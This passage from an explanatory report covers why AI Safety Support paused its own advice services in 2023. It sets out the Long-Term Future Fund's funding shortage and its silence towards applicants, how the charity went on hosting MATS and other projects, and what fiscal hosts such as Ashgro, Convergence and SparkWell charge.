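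Ashgro has a portal where project leaders can check how much money their projects have left instead of asking by email. A small staff handles other requests. Ashgro said in a job advertisement that work arrives as tickets and ranges from very basic tasks to open-ended problems. It warned applicants that they would keep doing some of the basic tasks for the foreseeable future because the team was small.

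In January 2025, Cause IQ listed Ashgro's California charity registration as "delinquent", which barred Ashgro from operating or soliciting for charitable purposes in the state. Charities active in California must register and file regular reports, and a missing form or fee can be enough to make them delinquent. Cause IQ doesn't give the reason, and the charity may have fixed the problem since. Ashgro's federal status was unaffected, and donors could still deduct their gifts. But its clients pay it to handle this kind of filing, so the lapse matters more than it would at a research group.

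## Why AI Safety Support paused its own services while hosting continued

The large grants described so far were for MATS and other hosted projects. AISS paid for its own coaching, events and newsletter from separate, much smaller grants. This money ran out in 2023, and Hepburn stopped the services.

### The grants for AISS's own work

Salaries were AI Safety Support's main cost from the start. In a 2020 funding appeal, AISS planned to spend most of the money on pay for Hepburn and Linsefors. They were already running monthly online discussion days but had put other projects, including the survey of career bottlenecks, on hold until they had enough money for at least a year.

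The EA Forum wiki entry *AI Safety Support (Organisation)* lists three grants up to July 2022. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave $25,000 in July 2021, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round in the first half of that year brought in $200,000. The FTX Future Fund, a cryptocurrency exchange's charitable fund, gave another $200,000 in May 2022. The grants total $425,000, about 6% of what Open Philanthropy gave the Australian charity for MATS. The list is probably incomplete, since it leaves out private gifts such as the donation for health coaching.

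FTX collapsed in November 2022, and some charities later returned its money to the bankruptcy estate. According to the wiki entry, AISS had received its FTX grant, but no public record shows whether AISS kept it. AISS's accounts are weak evidence that it did. CivicGraph lists a small surplus for the 2023 financial year, and AISS would probably have reported a large loss if it had spent the $200,000 and then repaid it that year. But AISS might have repaid the money later, or another charity might have received it on AISS's behalf, as Rethink Charity did with the $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

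### The announcement and Hepburn's reasons

Hepburn announced the pause on July 30, 2023, in a post titled "Shutting down AI Safety Support". He wrote that the organisation had already been on pause for a while. He had announced a new website, aisafety.training, that January, so the services probably stopped in the first half of the year. Despite the post's title, Hepburn called the closure an indefinite pause because AI Safety Support might reopen one day, possibly under someone else. The Australian charity would continue to support its other projects, which he expected to be unaffected.

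Hepburn gave few reasons at first, saying that lack of funding was part of the decision but not all of it, and that he was not looking for offers. When a commenter asked whether he had burnt out or run out of money, he replied, "Yes, burnt out. Yes, lack of funds." AISS had used up its money while waiting for the LTFF to decide on an application. By then, even if someone had funded AISS in full, he would not have wanted to be running it the next time it needed to raise money.

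Another commenter believed the cause was "100%" lack of funding, but added that restarting would be hard because people who don't get paid tend to quit and move on. Hepburn's account of his own reasons is more reliable, but the two accounts overlap. He wanted to avoid another round of fundraising, and the shortage of money had presumably helped to wear him out.

A grant in the spring might have kept AISS open for another year. By the end of July, AISS would also have needed a new leader, and Hepburn told a commenter that funding would no longer help.

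### How one funder's silence put off another

A few weeks before he learned why the LTFF had not decided, Hepburn talked to a donor who could have paid for a year of AISS's work. By his account, the donor's main hesitation was that the LTFF had still not decided. The misunderstanding developed as follows:

1. The LTFF ran short of money and delayed its decision on AISS.
2. It did not tell Hepburn the reason.
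3. The donor assumed that the LTFF had enough money to fund any project it liked.
4. On that assumption, a long delay looked like a sign of doubt, so the donor concluded that the LTFF had concerns that nobody had mentioned.
5. Hepburn could not correct this, because he didn't know the reason for the delay either.

An invented example shows how much the donor's assumption matters. Suppose the donor starts out 70% confident that AISS deserves funding. Suppose also that the LTFF, when it has plenty of money, leaves 10% of good applications undecided for months, compared with 40% of doubtful ones, which need more discussion. A long silence then lowers the donor's confidence to 37%.

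Now suppose the LTFF is short of money. It rejects most doubtful applications promptly but holds many good ones until it can fund them, so 60% of good applications and 20% of doubtful ones are still waiting. The same silence now raises the donor's confidence to 88%.

Once he knew about the shortage, Hepburn argued that the LTFF would already have rejected AISS if it had been below the fund's normal standard. He could have told the donor this, which might have solved his own problem and left the LTFF with one fewer application to handle.

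This is only Hepburn's side of a private conversation, and the donor might have declined anyway. The donor could also have asked the LTFF directly. But the donor was reasonable to give weight to the LTFF's opinion, since the LTFF had specialist staff and had funded AISS before.

### What was happening at the Long-Term Future Fund

Bergal and colleagues published the LTFF's finances on August 2, three days after Hepburn's announcement. The LTFF had $992,870 in reserves on July 3, enough for roughly one month at the rate it spent from March to May, about $1 million a month. It had put on hold about 40% of the grants that met its current standard, starting with the weakest. Hepburn learned the reason for his own delay within a few days of his announcement, quite possibly from the LTFF report.

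The shortage had been building for some time. At the end of 2022, the LTFF had raised its standard to a level that would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. EA Funds, which runs the LTFF, reported that donations had declined over the previous year. The LTFF was also trying to depend less on Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 45% of its money in 2022. Applications had risen from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in 2023.

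The fund managers assessing these applications mostly had other jobs. According to Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), they generally gave the fund three to ten hours a week, and EA Funds had one full-time employee. Bergal, who was stepping down as chair, wrote that the fund had become much less reliable since FTX collapsed. Bergal accepted a fair share of the blame and apologised to the applicants affected.

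The LTFF's median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, which is shorter than Hepburn's experience would suggest. Some applicants must have waited far longer than a month, though, because the mean over a longer period was 54 days. The median also predates the worst of the shortage and presumably excludes applications that were still unanswered. Hepburn did not say when he applied, so the length of AISS's wait is unknown.

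The LTFF does not appear to have replied publicly to Hepburn, but it did reply to someone with a similar complaint. In the comments on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), someone who had applied in late April said they had emailed twice in four months without an answer. The LTFF apologised for missing the emails and sent an explanation. Another commenter said they had just spoken to an applicant who did not know that the LTFF was putting grants on hold.

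Linchuan Zhang, a fund manager who posts as Linch, explained in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* that a lack of money was making the delays worse (Linch, 2023). Zhang said the LTFF was holding some applications until more money came in and trying to refer them to other funders, both of which took time. Zhang was also putting fundraising ahead of replying quickly to applicants. One critic replied that the LTFF's website still promised an answer within eight weeks, although its average was about two months.

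Hepburn mainly asked for better communication. He thought faster decisions would be harder to achieve, and that the LTFF could greatly improve applicants' experience without them. His case supports this. The LTFF could not have funded everyone it liked in July 2023, but it could have briefly told applicants that it was low on money and that a delay was not a sign of doubt, without promising anyone a grant.

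Money may not have been the only reason for AISS's delay, though. A former LTFF manager, commenting on Bergal's post, wrote that new organisations with substantial budgets took especially long to evaluate, so the LTFF found it easier to fund individuals. Managers also sometimes relied on Open Philanthropy's opinion of an organisation, much as the donor had waited for the LTFF.

AISS had few other funders to apply to. Open Philanthropy was already paying AI Safety Support Ltd for MATS, but none of its known grants to the charity were for AISS's own services. Oliver Habryka, another LTFF manager, guessed that most LTFF applicants who turned to Open Philanthropy would either wait many months or be advised to try funders such as the LTFF.

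The worst of the shortage soon passed. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* gives Zhang's September 2023 estimate of the gap as $450,000 a month over six months, or $2.7 million in total. By September 13, after a public appeal, the LTFF had raised $1.1 million, which Open Philanthropy's matching increased to $3.3 million (Linch, 2023). Zhang no longer considered the LTFF very short of money for that period. The improvement came too late for AISS, about six weeks after Hepburn's announcement.

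### Why the charity could go on hosting

A natural explanation is that hosting pays for itself, because a host's fees grow with the grants it handles. AISS's free advice brought in no money, and charging for it would have made little sense because many of the people it helped were early in their careers and had no funding yet.

This is how Ashgro works, with fees from its projects paying for most of its operations team. But no public source shows that AISS charged a fee, so the explanation is unproven in its case.

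By the time of the pause, Open Philanthropy had recommended about $2.8 million to AI Safety Support Ltd for MATS. A 5% fee, for example, would have produced $139,000, more than half as much as the $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If the charity had earned that much and spent little on hosting, AISS would have had money to operate while it waited for the LTFF. Since it ran out of money, the charity probably charged very little or spent most of its fees on hosting.

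The charity also had to keep its projects' money separate, so it could hold more than a million dollars while AISS had no money for salaries.

Stopping the hosting would have been harder than stopping the advice. Open Philanthropy had recommended another $1.2 million for the summer 2023 MATS program a month before Hepburn's announcement. If AISS had closed, MATS and the other projects would have had to find new hosts and arrange contracts with them, possibly while people were waiting to be paid. Newcomers lost a useful service when AISS stopped meeting them, but AISS did not break any contracts with them.

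Hosted projects normally raise their own money, so hosting also spared Hepburn fundraising, the task he most wanted to avoid. He evidently had not tired of operations work in general, since he went on to lead Ashgro. One commenter on his announcement was already looking forward to Ashgro as his new project.

### What other providers offer

Other organisations' prices suggest that fees can support hosting, but mostly for projects above a certain size. Convergence Analysis charges 7%, so a project at its $100,000 minimum brings in about $7,000 a year to cover all the administration, while a $20,000 project would bring in only $1,400. Convergence also promises applicants a yes or no within two weeks of a first call, a kind of certainty that Hepburn didn't have.

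SparkWell, a program of the US charity Anti Entropy, also charges a 7% fee, which applies to the money a project raises or receives. It hosts projects for six, 12 or 24 months and prepares them to become independent. Each project gets a bank account, a company card, regular check-ins and a mentor. SparkWell also received a grant from EA Funds to develop its resources, so even a host that charges fees may need donors to get started.

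Impact Ops is an agency that sells help with finance, recruitment and setting up legal entities, but it does not host projects. SparkWell itself pays it for bookkeeping. A project with its own charity can use such an agency without giving up control of its money. According to *How to accelerate your new EA organization*, these providers usually charge by the hour or a flat weekly or monthly rate.

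According to these providers, founders rarely have all the skills needed to run an organisation. The Rethink Priorities employee who wrote that guide imagines a project that needs 2,000 hours of operations work a year, split equally between compliance, finance, human resources and recruiting. That is roughly one full-time job, but few people are good at all four. The guide therefore recommends hiring a specialist for 500 hours in each area. The employee guesses that specialists might also need 5–15% fewer hours in total, but calls this estimate speculative.

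None of these organisations replaced AISS's free services. SparkWell's mentoring comes closest, but it is only for projects that SparkWell has accepted. A host that charges a percentage of funding would earn nothing from a newcomer with no project or grant. The commenter who welcomed Ashgro hoped that AI Safety Quest, a grassroots group, would take over several of AISS's main duties towards newcomers. The AI Alignment Slack also stayed open. Hepburn found that moderating it took little work, and he wanted somebody else to take it over.
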